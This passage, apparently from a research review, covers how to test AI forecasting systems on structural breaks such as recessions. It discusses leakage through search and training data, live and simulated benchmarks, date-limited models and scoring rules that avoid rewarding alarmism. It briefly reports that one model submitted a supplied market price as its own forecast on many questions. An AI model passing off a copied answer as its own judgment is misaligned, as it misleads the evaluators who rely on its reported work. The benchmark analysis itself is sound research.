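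This is an inference, but two experiments come close to testing it. Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to the older questions collected by Halawi and colleagues, then applied it to ForecastBench. The score was 0.1104, compared with 0.1140 without the correction and 0.1071 when they fitted it to ForecastBench questions. Fitting the correction to different questions therefore lost about half the benefit. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, lost nearly all of its benefit.

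Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, forecast whether announced company mergers would succeed. On one score, which gave extra weight to outcomes that share prices had made look unlikely, Platt scaling worsened GPT-4o's result from 0.226 to 0.247, while isotonic regression improved it to 0.219. The completion rate was about 84% both before and during the test period, so this is evidence about surprises under fairly stable conditions rather than about a structural break.

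### When news makes forecasts worse

A system can find relevant news and still forecast worse because of it. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from January to July 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts. They removed any article they found to be dated after the question's creation. The share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models, was:

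| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each topic had only 25 questions, so these differences are rough. Over all topics, accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 62%.

The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40. A forecaster that gives the correct answer at least a 50% probability on 88% of questions can't score worse than 0.34. The scoring probably treated some confident "no" answers as confident "yes" answers.

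Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news made models' forecasts worse, one of which is recency bias. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading about record highs, it switched to predicting that the index would be above that level, with 54% confidence.

Models also gave too much weight to rumours. One correctly forecast that American tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. In other cases, the news led models to misread the question. One model took a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, to be about the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the search results were about the show.

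Recency bias hurts forecasts in calm periods but could help at a break. In the earlier growth example, the forecaster who repeated the last value also did worse before the break and better after it. A system that overreacts to headlines in an ordinary month might have done well in March 2020. In a test without breaks, this tendency will only lower a system's score.

Newer models benefit from search more consistently. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions with an as-of date of 1 July 2026, and search improved every model's average score. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from about 0.21 to 0.17. With search, the models' average performance went from worse than a 50% guess to better on 41 questions, but from better to worse on 11. On another 76, it was worse than a guess with or without search.

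These models still make similar mistakes. Some expected India's space agency to launch a test flight by mid-September because of a launch window relayed on social media, although newer official guidance pointed to the end of the year or later. Models also applied the production timeline of a gold Trump coin to a separate $1 coin, which the US Mint released much faster.

Search can't correct a mistaken expert consensus. The models gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's remake of *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. The models that found the more pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes.

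The 2021 inflation surge could have caused the same problem, because a system searching in February of that year would have found professional forecasts that were far too low. Search seems most useful at turning points like the Bank of Korea's, where the published evidence already pointed to a change.

### Searching a stored copy of the web

Date limits on live search engines let later information through, so some researchers build a frozen web corpus. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains how the company, which develops AI forecasters, makes one. For each forecasting question, its research agents collect everything they can find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web pages. Most are news, but some are datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. The system being tested later searches these pages without internet access.

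FutureSearch's first benchmark of this kind, Bench to the Future, had 299 questions from early 2025. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues present its successor in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. The new benchmark has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved in December, with an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. An agent can search and open these pages in up to ten rounds, and typically reads five to 20 of them in full.

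Stored pages let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions, and so separate skill at research from skill at judgment. Liptay and colleagues first let each model do its own research, then gave every model the same research summaries and allowed no further searching.

| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
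| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when each model did its own research, but Gemini was the best when the models used shared summaries. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better evidence. The gap in judgment also depends on the instructions, since Gemini improved to 0.129 when given the summaries and a more detailed prompt.

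Stored searches can also be used to study how forecasts go wrong. Human experts reviewed 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a stronger system, and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One type of error, which structural breaks make more likely, was to rely on a historical frequency after something had disrupted the process behind it.

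In another case, the agent gave a Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled the bill for a vote but had never voted on it. The agent ran 17 searches about the bill's number and procedure but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the agent found material about COP30 but still gave only 35%, so better research alone would not have fixed the forecast.

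A frozen corpus can still leak later information through the order of its search results. Wang and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's tool takes this order from a live Google search, then removes pages that aren't in the corpus.

The capture date also matters. In one published example, the question was whether Nigerian university staff would start a new strike on or after 15 October. The agent read reports from as late as 21 October, so it had information that was unavailable to anyone forecasting on 15 October. This would make a comparison with a crowd forecast from 15 October unfair, even though it doesn't give away the answer.

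Freezing the pages also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of leakage. A store of pages captured before a break can therefore test only models trained before that break, so researchers can't keep a set of past breaks for testing future models.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that frozen snapshots cut agents off from the wider web. Its system lets agents search the live web through a filter that removes later information. But Wang and colleagues note that the filter reads both the question and its answer, so the outcome can affect which pages get through. In one case, the filter withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result.

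Wang and colleagues combine live pages with a stored archive that holds only pages captured before the as-of date. A language model without access to the question or its answer checks whether the text of each live page was public before that date. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from using both sources, so most of the improvement can't have come from leaked pages.

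### Forecasting mergers without the web

Jajal and colleagues avoid leaky web pages by banning the open web and news feeds. Their system reads only timestamped sources, such as regulatory filings, company transcripts, shareholder records and commercial research. Twelve agents examine different aspects of a merger, including its financing and the risk that regulators will block it. A version of GPT-4o with extra training then makes the forecast.

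The training used 1,244 deals from January 2022 to January 2025. For each deal, a model that knew the outcome identified which facts available beforehand had mattered. Another model used that analysis to write an example forecast. On 404 later deals, the system scored 0.151 on a version of the Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal weight. GPT-4o without the extra training scored 0.201.

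Training on hindsight teaches the model which warning signs mattered in one period, though it doesn't leak the outcomes of the later deals. If a new government changed how it reviewed mergers, some of those signs could become less predictive. The test doesn't measure how well the system would forecast after such a break.

The strict limit on sources also has a cost. GPT-5 classified the causes of the system's 100 worst errors:

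| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missing, outdated or incorrect information | 60 |
| Relevant information available but underweighted | 20 |
| Right risks but wrong probability | 17 |
| Outside shock | 3 |

In one case, the system gave a deal a 75% chance of a good outcome for shareholders because its sources didn't mention that the target's board had publicly rejected the offer. Jajal and colleagues say web search would reduce such gaps. The low count for outside shocks is weak evidence that shocks rarely matter, because it is easy in hindsight to find a missing fact that would have changed a forecast. Mergers also fail mostly for reasons specific to each deal, which isn't true of changes in national output or inflation.

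### Would the archive hold the first signs of a break?

A store of pages collected for one question reflects what seemed relevant when someone asked it. Suppose researchers had built one in the first days of January 2020 for a question about US output that spring. Their agents would probably have collected pages about interest rates, trade disputes and consumer spending, but perhaps none about an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. In that case, a system that later searched the store for disease outbreaks would find nothing and score no better than one that never searched for them. The test would therefore fail to measure the ability that matters most at a break, which is searching for causes that did not seem relevant before.

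A store of ten thousand pages can still include material that the agent didn't look for in its first run. The store for the Brazilian bill, for example, contained material about COP30. But COP30 was a scheduled event that journalists covered heavily. The first reports of an unexpected break are likely to be fewer and harder to connect with the question.

An archive collected without any question in mind is better for this purpose. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources day by day. Agents read each day's news from the first three months of 2026 and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. Unlike a single forecast, these revisions can show how quickly a system reacts to a change.

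In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, until the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update. Several models also treated their own earlier notes as established facts, which made them overconfident. Those notes would be out of date after a structural break.

General news archives have gaps too. Wang and colleagues built one with about 20 million news pages, all in English, but it lacks many pages from companies and government agencies. It also includes 684 Wikipedia articles, but they chose these to match the questions. The first signs of a break might appear in a local-language newspaper or a health department notice, which such an archive would not include.

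Before using an archive to test forecasts of a particular break, researchers could check for this by listing the earliest public reports of the break and counting how many the archive contains. They shouldn't add the missing ones, because choosing pages with hindsight would leak information. If the archive contains none, a poor score is weak evidence that a system lacks foresight. Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive behind both news collections, has gathered news pages since 2016, so it may well hold reports from the first weeks of the pandemic.

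## Which test designs shut leakage out, and how many breaks can they catch?

A frozen web corpus limits what a model can look up, but not what it learned in training. Researchers can avoid leakage from training by asking about events that haven't happened yet, by training a model only on text written before the events, or by inventing a world that nobody has written about. These designs differ greatly in how many structural breaks they can include and how long researchers must wait for one.

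### Live tests

ForecastBench is the live test with the most detailed public documentation. Its software adds new questions to a bank every night (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The software creates dataset questions by filling in fixed templates with series on conflicts, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia records.

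Every two weeks the organizers draw a new set of questions from the bank. By October 2025 a round had 250 of each type, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. One dataset question asked whether a Cleveland Fed measure of expected inflation would be higher on 28 September 2026 than a year earlier.

Teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, too little time to answer them all by hand. A model gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one per date, with dates ranging from seven days to ten years ahead. The organizers store the forecasts and score them nightly as outcomes arrive.

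Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the platform's latest crowd forecast, because crowds tend to move towards the truth as the deadline approaches. This provisional score, where lower is better, could penalize a model that predicts a break before the crowd does. If the model gives a coup 60% while the crowd stays at 10%, its provisional score is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, and a model that copies the crowd gets 0. If the coup then happens, the first model's final score is 0.16 and the copying model's is 0.81. Anyone studying breaks with ForecastBench should therefore use only final scores.

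No web page or training text can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so this design gives the best available protection against temporal leakage for a current model. The templates also keep hindsight out of the choice of questions.

Even in a live test, however, a model may copy a forecast instead of making its own. Models in ForecastBench's tournament receive a recent market price with each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions. Across all 122, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. The organizers also run a baseline version in which models don't see the price.

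ForecastBench's early scores mostly cover short horizons. A model joins the leaderboard after 50 days, when only its seven-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, makes a similar criticism of the resolved questions as a whole. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in finding fault, but the criticism follows from the benchmark's design. Economists' worst failures to predict recessions were in forecasts made a year ahead, and ForecastBench takes a year to score forecasts at that horizon.

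In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced three changes for the autumn: a new round of superforecaster predictions, updated dataset questions, and questions that ask for quantiles. It is unclear whether these have happened yet. The quantile questions would be the most useful for studying breaks, because they would show whether a model had widened its range before a series moved.

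FutureX, another live test, collects new questions from websites every day and tests agents that can search the web. Prophet Arena uses questions from live prediction markets, gives every model the same background material, and calculates what bets based on each model's forecasts would have earned. LiveMacroEval applies live testing to economic statistics.

Live tests share one drawback with frozen web corpora, which is that each break can test only the models that existed before it.

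### How often does a break come along?

The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, or about one every six years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that at least one begins within T years is

1 − e^(−T/6)

which is 15% for one year and 81% for ten. A team that tests its current model for a year will therefore probably see no American recession at all.

Loungani and Trehan point out that one country's recent history contains too few recessions for reliable statistics, so economists pool many countries. If each country has one recession per decade, 60 countries yield about six a year. In the sample An and colleagues used, output fell in 11.7% of country-years. That rate would give about seven such country-years annually among 60 countries, although it counts a two-year slump twice.

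Would six a year be enough? Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one model forecasts recessions better than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d in average Brier score, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

independent recessions, where s is the standard deviation of the difference from one recession to the next. If d is 0.1, which is a large gap, and s is 0.3, n is 71. At six a year, that takes twelve years.

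Recessions in different countries are not independent. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, Ahir and Loungani count nearly 50 countries in recession in 2009 and another 15 that entered one in 2012. A model that failed to foresee the global slump would have missed most of the 2009 recessions for the same reason.

The loss of information can be estimated. If the differences in score have a correlation of r with each other, n recessions from one shock carry as much information as

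n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose a decade brings 60 recessions, 40 of them from one global slump and 20 from separate causes. If r is 0.5 within the slump, its 40 recessions are worth about two. The whole decade is then worth about 22, and the researcher needs 32 years to reach 71. That calculation assumes that the researcher gives the slump less weight. A simple average over all 60 recessions would be worth only about four independent ones.

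Recessions are also an imperfect stand-in for structural breaks, since a recession can happen without one and breaks occur in many things besides output. ForecastBench's conflict series, for example, cover countries all over the world, and a coup in one usually has little to do with a coup in another. A live test on many subjects will therefore contain more independent breaks than the recession count suggests. Researchers would have to identify these breaks with a rule fixed in advance to avoid choosing cases with hindsight.

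### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can train models only on text from before a chosen past date instead of waiting for new events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a model for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT generates text, while ChronoBERT fills in missing words and converts text into numbers for use in a statistical forecast.

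The researchers trained the first models on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, repeating it several times because they had so little. Each later model started from the previous year's version and trained on one more year of text. A researcher can therefore question the 2007 model about 2008 and the 2019 model about 2020 without waiting for new events to happen.

The design works only if the models saw no text from after their cutoffs. He et al. checked this by asking each ChronoBERT model to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No model named a president who first took office after its cutoff. The only correct answer about an election after a model's cutoff came from the 2020 model, which named Donald Trump for 2024, probably because he was the president most prominent in its training data.

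In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) then trained versions of ChronoGPT to follow instructions and tested them on six major events, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. The models were right in 76 of the 80 cases where the event fell before their cutoff, and in none of the 76 cases where it fell after. When asked about 2020, most of the models with earlier cutoffs named an old influenza, such as the Asian flu.

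These checks would catch large leaks but could miss small ones. The same models identified only 67 of the 83 presidents they should have been able to name, so a model can fail to name something that was in its training data. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check on their own twelve models, which have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the words of a text, on company headlines from each quarter. For the 2020 model, perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff. This check covers much more than a few famous events, but averaging perplexity could still hide a small number of leaked pages.

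Yan and colleagues also selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A copy made in 2015 can't contain anything from 2016, so this avoids the problem Paleka and colleagues found with date filters on search engines.

Later knowledge can still enter when developers teach a model to follow instructions, because most of the example conversations are recent. He et al. had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those it was fully confident could date from before 2000, though they acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have made mistakes. Yan et al. had a modern model write questions and answers using only words from a page of the right year, plus connecting words such as pronouns. But a modern model also chose the pages, and its later knowledge may have slightly influenced the selection.

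### How capable are these models?

The largest modern series comes from Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. Their models have up to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from up to a trillion tokens. Kelly and colleagues conclude that removing leakage costs "very little" performance, but their results support this only for some tasks:

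| Test | Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model | Gemma-3-4B, a similar-sized Google model with no date limit |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79% | 80% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 72% | 76% |
| ARC-easy (school science questions) | 54% | 82% |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 35% | 55% |

Yan and colleagues found that their own models scored between 23 and 26% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, as did ChronoGPT and the models by Kelly and colleagues. Guessing gives 25%. Several small models trained without a date limit did no better, so the main cause of the low scores is probably the models' size rather than the text missing from their training.

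A model at this level can't do what current forecasting systems do. The models by Yan and Kelly and their colleagues can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (roughly 1,500 English words), so they couldn't read many search results at once. If one of them failed to predict the 2008 crisis from the news of 2007, it would most likely be because it couldn't understand the news. We could infer almost nothing from that failure about how a frontier model would have done with the same information.

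A frontier developer could close this gap only by repeating a very expensive training run for every cutoff. Even that wouldn't be enough for early cutoffs, because too little text exists from before them. He and colleagues had 7 billion tokens from before 2000, whereas even Qwen-1.5-1.8B, a small model they used for comparison, learned from 2.2 trillion, over 300 times as many.

talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, shows how far back the approach can go. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, so all twelve American recessions since 1948 lie in its future. They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, which allows a direct comparison. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens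 of historical text, enough for a model on the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022.

An early cutoff also leaves a model without the background it needs to forecast much later events. Talkie's developers measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model, and found that the surprise rose after 1930, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s. Economists developed modern national accounts after talkie's cutoff, so a prompt would first have to explain GDP. If the model then misjudged the 1973 recession, the error would mostly reflect four decades of missing history.

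### Using old models as a control

Date-limited models may be more useful for measuring leakage in other models than for forecasting breaks themselves. In a test by He and colleagues, the date-limited model ChronoGPT classified company news as good or bad. Trading on its answers produced a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models whose training data covered the test period. The researchers infer that at least 54 to 62% of those two models' apparent skill survives without leakage. The share could be higher, because ChronoGPT is also smaller and had much less training. At a break, however, a weak model might have no skill at all. The lower bound would then be zero, and the comparison could not show how much of the other models' apparent skill came from leakage.

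Comparing two cutoffs within one model family is cleaner. Yan and colleagues rated each year's headlines with the model from the year before, then again with the 2024 model, whose training data covered the outcomes. A typical difference in the earlier models' ratings was associated with a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. With the 2024 model, the difference in return was 0.330 points, about a sixth larger. ChronoGPT showed no significant gain from later knowledge, which may be why He and colleagues judged leakage to be modest. Yan and colleagues link the lack of gain to ChronoGPT's generally weak performance. If they are right, finding little leakage in a weak model does not show that a strong model would have little too.

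Arunkumar and colleagues show why such a control is necessary. They gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, which would be 50% for guessing at random. ChronoGPT's 2011 model reached 60% on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it can't have read about. It may have learned which answers fit which kinds of date. A researcher who compared a modern model with 50% would therefore mistake some guesswork for memory. Six of the seven modern models still beat a version of ChronoGPT that never saw the outcomes, so they probably remember some of them.

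### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, a researcher writes a program that generates a history with breaks at random dates, then shows the model only the part before the as-of date. Xu and colleagues name both simulated and live benchmarks as protection against memorized outcomes. ForecastBench-Sim is an example of a simulated benchmark. The researcher can generate 71 independent breaks in minutes. The researcher can also run the simulation with and without a break, using the same random noise, so that any difference in the model's forecasts must come from the break.

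Simulation has another advantage that neither of the other designs can offer: the researcher knows the true probabilities. Suppose quarterly growth has a mean of 3%, a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 5% chance each quarter of a permanent fall in the mean to 1%. After a long run of readings near 3, growth comes in at 1.4%. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a break = prior odds × (likelihood of the reading after a break / likelihood without a break)

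The prior odds are 0.05/0.95, and a reading of 1.4 is about 3.3 times as likely after a break as before one, so the correct probability that a break has happened is 15%. If the next reading is 0.7, that probability rises to 76%.

A model that answers 80% after the first reading has overreacted, even if a break did happen in that run, and one that still answers 15% after the second reading has reacted too slowly. Nobody can calculate the correct probability for a real event such as the 2020 recession.

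Simulated histories can leak too, though researchers can prevent it. If the program and its output are public, later models may train on them, so each test needs newly generated histories. A model could also recall COVID-19 when given a simulated epidemic that copies its course under another name.

It is harder to establish whether the results transfer to the real world. The average score doesn't, because it depends on the break frequency and size that the designer chose. Researchers would need to vary both and check whether one model still outscores another.

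Errors in handling evidence seem more likely to transfer to real forecasts. If a model keeps forecasting 3% after five quarters near 1%, it is failing to update, and it could do the same when forecasting real inflation. But it might reason better about a familiar economy than about an unlabelled series of numbers.

Success in a simulation is less informative about real breaks, because a simulation contains only the kinds of break that its designer thought of, and a model can score well by recognizing them. The pandemic, for example, was a kind of shock that most economic models did not include. Simulations with news reports have a similar weakness, because the designer or another language model has to write the reports.

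Researchers could partly check this by testing the same models in a simulation and in a live test. If the models ranked very differently in the two on ordinary questions, researchers would have little reason to trust the simulation on breaks. Similar rankings would be encouraging, but they would come mostly from calm periods.

| Design | Leakage protection | Independent breaks | Realism | Waiting time |
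|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | Very strong, since the outcome doesn't exist yet | Few: recessions in 60 countries may be worth about two a year | High: current models, real events and real news | Years |
| Date-limited model | Strong if the dates of the training text are right | Few: three American recessions since 1999, more with older cutoffs or more countries | Real events, but models far below the frontier | None once the model exists |
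| Simulated world | Very strong if the histories are new and don't copy real events | As many as the researcher wants | Low: only the breaks that the designer thought of | None |

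## How can accuracy at breaks be scored fairly?

Whatever test design researchers use, they have to decide which forecasts to score. If they score only the forecasts made before breaks that really happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether output in some country will fall sharply within a year, and in five cases it does. Each of three forecasters picks a single answer and gives it to all 100 questions.

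| Constant forecast | Mean Brier score, all 100 questions | Mean Brier score, the five events |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.8575 | 0.0025 |

The order reverses completely, although none of the three can tell the five countries from the other 95. The Brier score is proper only if the outcome doesn't affect which questions are scored. If only the "yes" cases are scored, a forecaster gets the best score by answering 100% to everything, whatever they believe.

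Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in real forecasts of US growth from 1985 to 2011. They compared a simple model, which predicts growth from its recent values, with a version whose coefficients and volatility can drift over time. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the drifting version had the better CRPS over all quarters, 0.329 against 0.359. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, its CRPS was worse, 0.970 against 0.870. A researcher who scored only those weak quarters would therefore have chosen the simple model.

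The same restriction gave an absurd result for inflation. When scored only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models in the study seemed to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

In simulations, the reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable. Breaks are hard to predict, so the problem is probably worst there. The problem also affects the reputations of human experts. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, lab experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgment.

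Weather forecasters are now debating how to score AI models on extreme events. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared a leading physics-based model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model generally did better when scored only on records that occurred. It missed 47% of heat records, while Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that the physics-based model predicted did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. On a score that also counted false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times.

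Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. Similarly, a language model that readily makes dramatic forecasts could appear better at predicting breaks without having more information about them.

### Choosing the cases beforehand

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by choosing cases with a rule that uses only information available on the as-of date. They might take every quarter in which short-term interest rates were above long-term ones, a common recession signal, or every week in which a state's reported infections had doubled within a month. They then score every selected case, whether or not a break followed. Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by the forecast is also safe. For example, a researcher can take every occasion on which a model gave a break a probability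 above 50% and count how many were followed by a break.

Merrill and colleagues used both good and risky ways of choosing cases. They sorted questions about a strategy game by whether a decline was a common outcome, before checking how the scores related to the models' general capability. For measles, they used every season with adequate data. But they chose their COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing the trend had reversed, so those results are more exposed to the dilemma.

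A rule fixed beforehand will miss breaks that gave no sign in the data it uses. If a rule based on interest rates had picked out early 2020, the virus would not have been the reason. Hindsight can also influence the choice of rule, since researchers know which signals preceded the famous recessions. They can reduce this risk by applying the rule to countries or periods they haven't examined.

Even a good selection of events can make a comparison unfair if only one of the forecasters knows about it. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a city simulator 1,000 times from each starting point, which gave them a close estimate of each event's true probability. They selected rare events, with a probability of 5% or less, so no single outcome influenced the choice. All 24 language models overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts between 5% and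 30% when the true average was 1.5%.

None of the models beat a constant forecast of 5%. But that forecast relies on knowing that every selected question has a probability of at most 5%, which the models didn't know. Sixteen of the 24 models beat a fairer baseline, the average frequency of the same event in other cities.

### Including the false alarms

Scoring every calm period may be expensive if a system runs dozens of searches per question. Researchers can instead score a random sample of the calm periods and give each one more weight. In the example with 100 questions, they could keep all five events and 19 of the 95 non-events, then count each sampled non-event five times. The forecaster who always says 5% still gets a score of 0.0475.

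When a score includes every question, ordinary questions can hide skill at rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 overall, a better result because lower scores are better. Researchers should therefore report the groups separately, if they defined the groups without using the outcomes.

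The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecasts score 4.6 and 6.9. Lee and colleagues use a logarithmic measure for their rare events. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the average logarithmic score infinite, so researchers have to set a minimum probability.

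### Scores weighted towards a region of outcomes

For forecasts of a number, researchers can keep all the cases but concentrate the score on the outcomes they care about. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight w(z) inside the usual formula:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − I(z ≥ y))² dz

To focus on recessions, w can be 1 for growth rates below zero and 0 above. Suppose growth is 2% in nine years out of ten and −2% in the tenth. An optimist always forecasts 3%, and a pessimist always forecasts −2%.

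| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS, recession years only | 5.0 | 0 |
| Weighted score in a recession year | 2.0 | 0 |
| Weighted score in a normal year | 0 | 2.0 |
| Weighted score, average over all years | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The pessimist gets a perfect score if only recessions count, but the weighted score also penalizes the nine false alarms. The weighted score stays proper because its weight depends on the possible outcomes z, not on the actual outcome y. Multiplying the ordinary score by a weight that depends on y would bring back the dilemma.

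Weighted scores can reveal differences that an overall average hides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) mentions an earlier comparison in which a weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance.

If a weighted score's threshold is so extreme that no outcome in the sample passes it, the forecaster who gives such outcomes the lowest probability wins, even if that probability is far too low. Lerch and colleagues saw this in simulations where extreme outcomes were more likely than a normal distribution implies. They also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster.

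Some weighted scores also penalize one kind of error more than another in a way that isn't obvious. The weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. That may be a poor choice for anyone who worries more about missing an epidemic than about a false alarm.

A more basic problem is that a structural break doesn't have to produce an extreme outcome. A score based only on negative growth could miss a fall in trend growth from 3% to 1%. Weighted scores are therefore best for breaks that lead to known kinds of damage, such as mass unemployment.

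### Two hundred questions about one break

A researcher could write 200 questions about the 2020 pandemic, covering unemployment in each state, air travel, oil prices and so on. Like recessions from one global slump, they would not count as separate observations. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the formula used for those recessions gives an effective number of

200 / (1 + 199 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

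Adding 1,800 more questions about the pandemic would still leave the effective sample size at about two. Spreading the original 200 questions over ten unrelated breaks, with the same correlation within each, would raise it to about 19.

Ignoring the correlation between questions can make noise look like a real difference between models. Suppose two models differ by 0.1 in average Brier score, and the standard deviation of the difference across questions is 0.3. If there are 200 independent questions, the standard error is 0.021, and the gap is almost five standard errors. If correlation reduces the 200 questions to two effective observations, the standard error is 0.21, and the gap is less than half a standard error.

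Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, clustering made the standard error three times as large. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because difficulty that affects both cancels out. At a break, this removes much of the effect of a surprise that both models missed. It doesn't help much if only one model predicted the break, since the difference in their scores then has the same cause on every question.

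Clustered standard errors usually need at least about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a test of cultural values in language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that even clustered error bars were too narrow for small tests, and that Bayesian methods did better. But no method can estimate from one pandemic how much a model's performance varies from one break to another.

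A single break can also outweigh a long record of ordinary data. *4Cast Lab* (2026) tested ten statistical and machine-learning models on 185 months of US unemployment, including the jump from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020. The errors from that break dominated the results, and the statistical tests could not rule out any of the ten models as the best.

Forecasters can also benefit from gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose every question in a test depends on one election in which each side has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1, for a worse average of 0.5. But if four gamblers pick sides at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score and tops the ranking. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate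 test periods, each with its own as-of date, so that no single event decides them all.

### Warning, loss and recovery

A single average can't show whether a forecaster saw a break coming, suffered less when it arrived or adapted quickly afterwards. These abilities need separate measures, because they can come apart. The two forecasters in the earlier table of growth rates, where the mean fell from 3% to 1% in quarter 6, show how:

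| | Always forecasts the old mean | Repeats the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the break | None | None |
| Average error, four quarters before | 0.30 | 0.65 |
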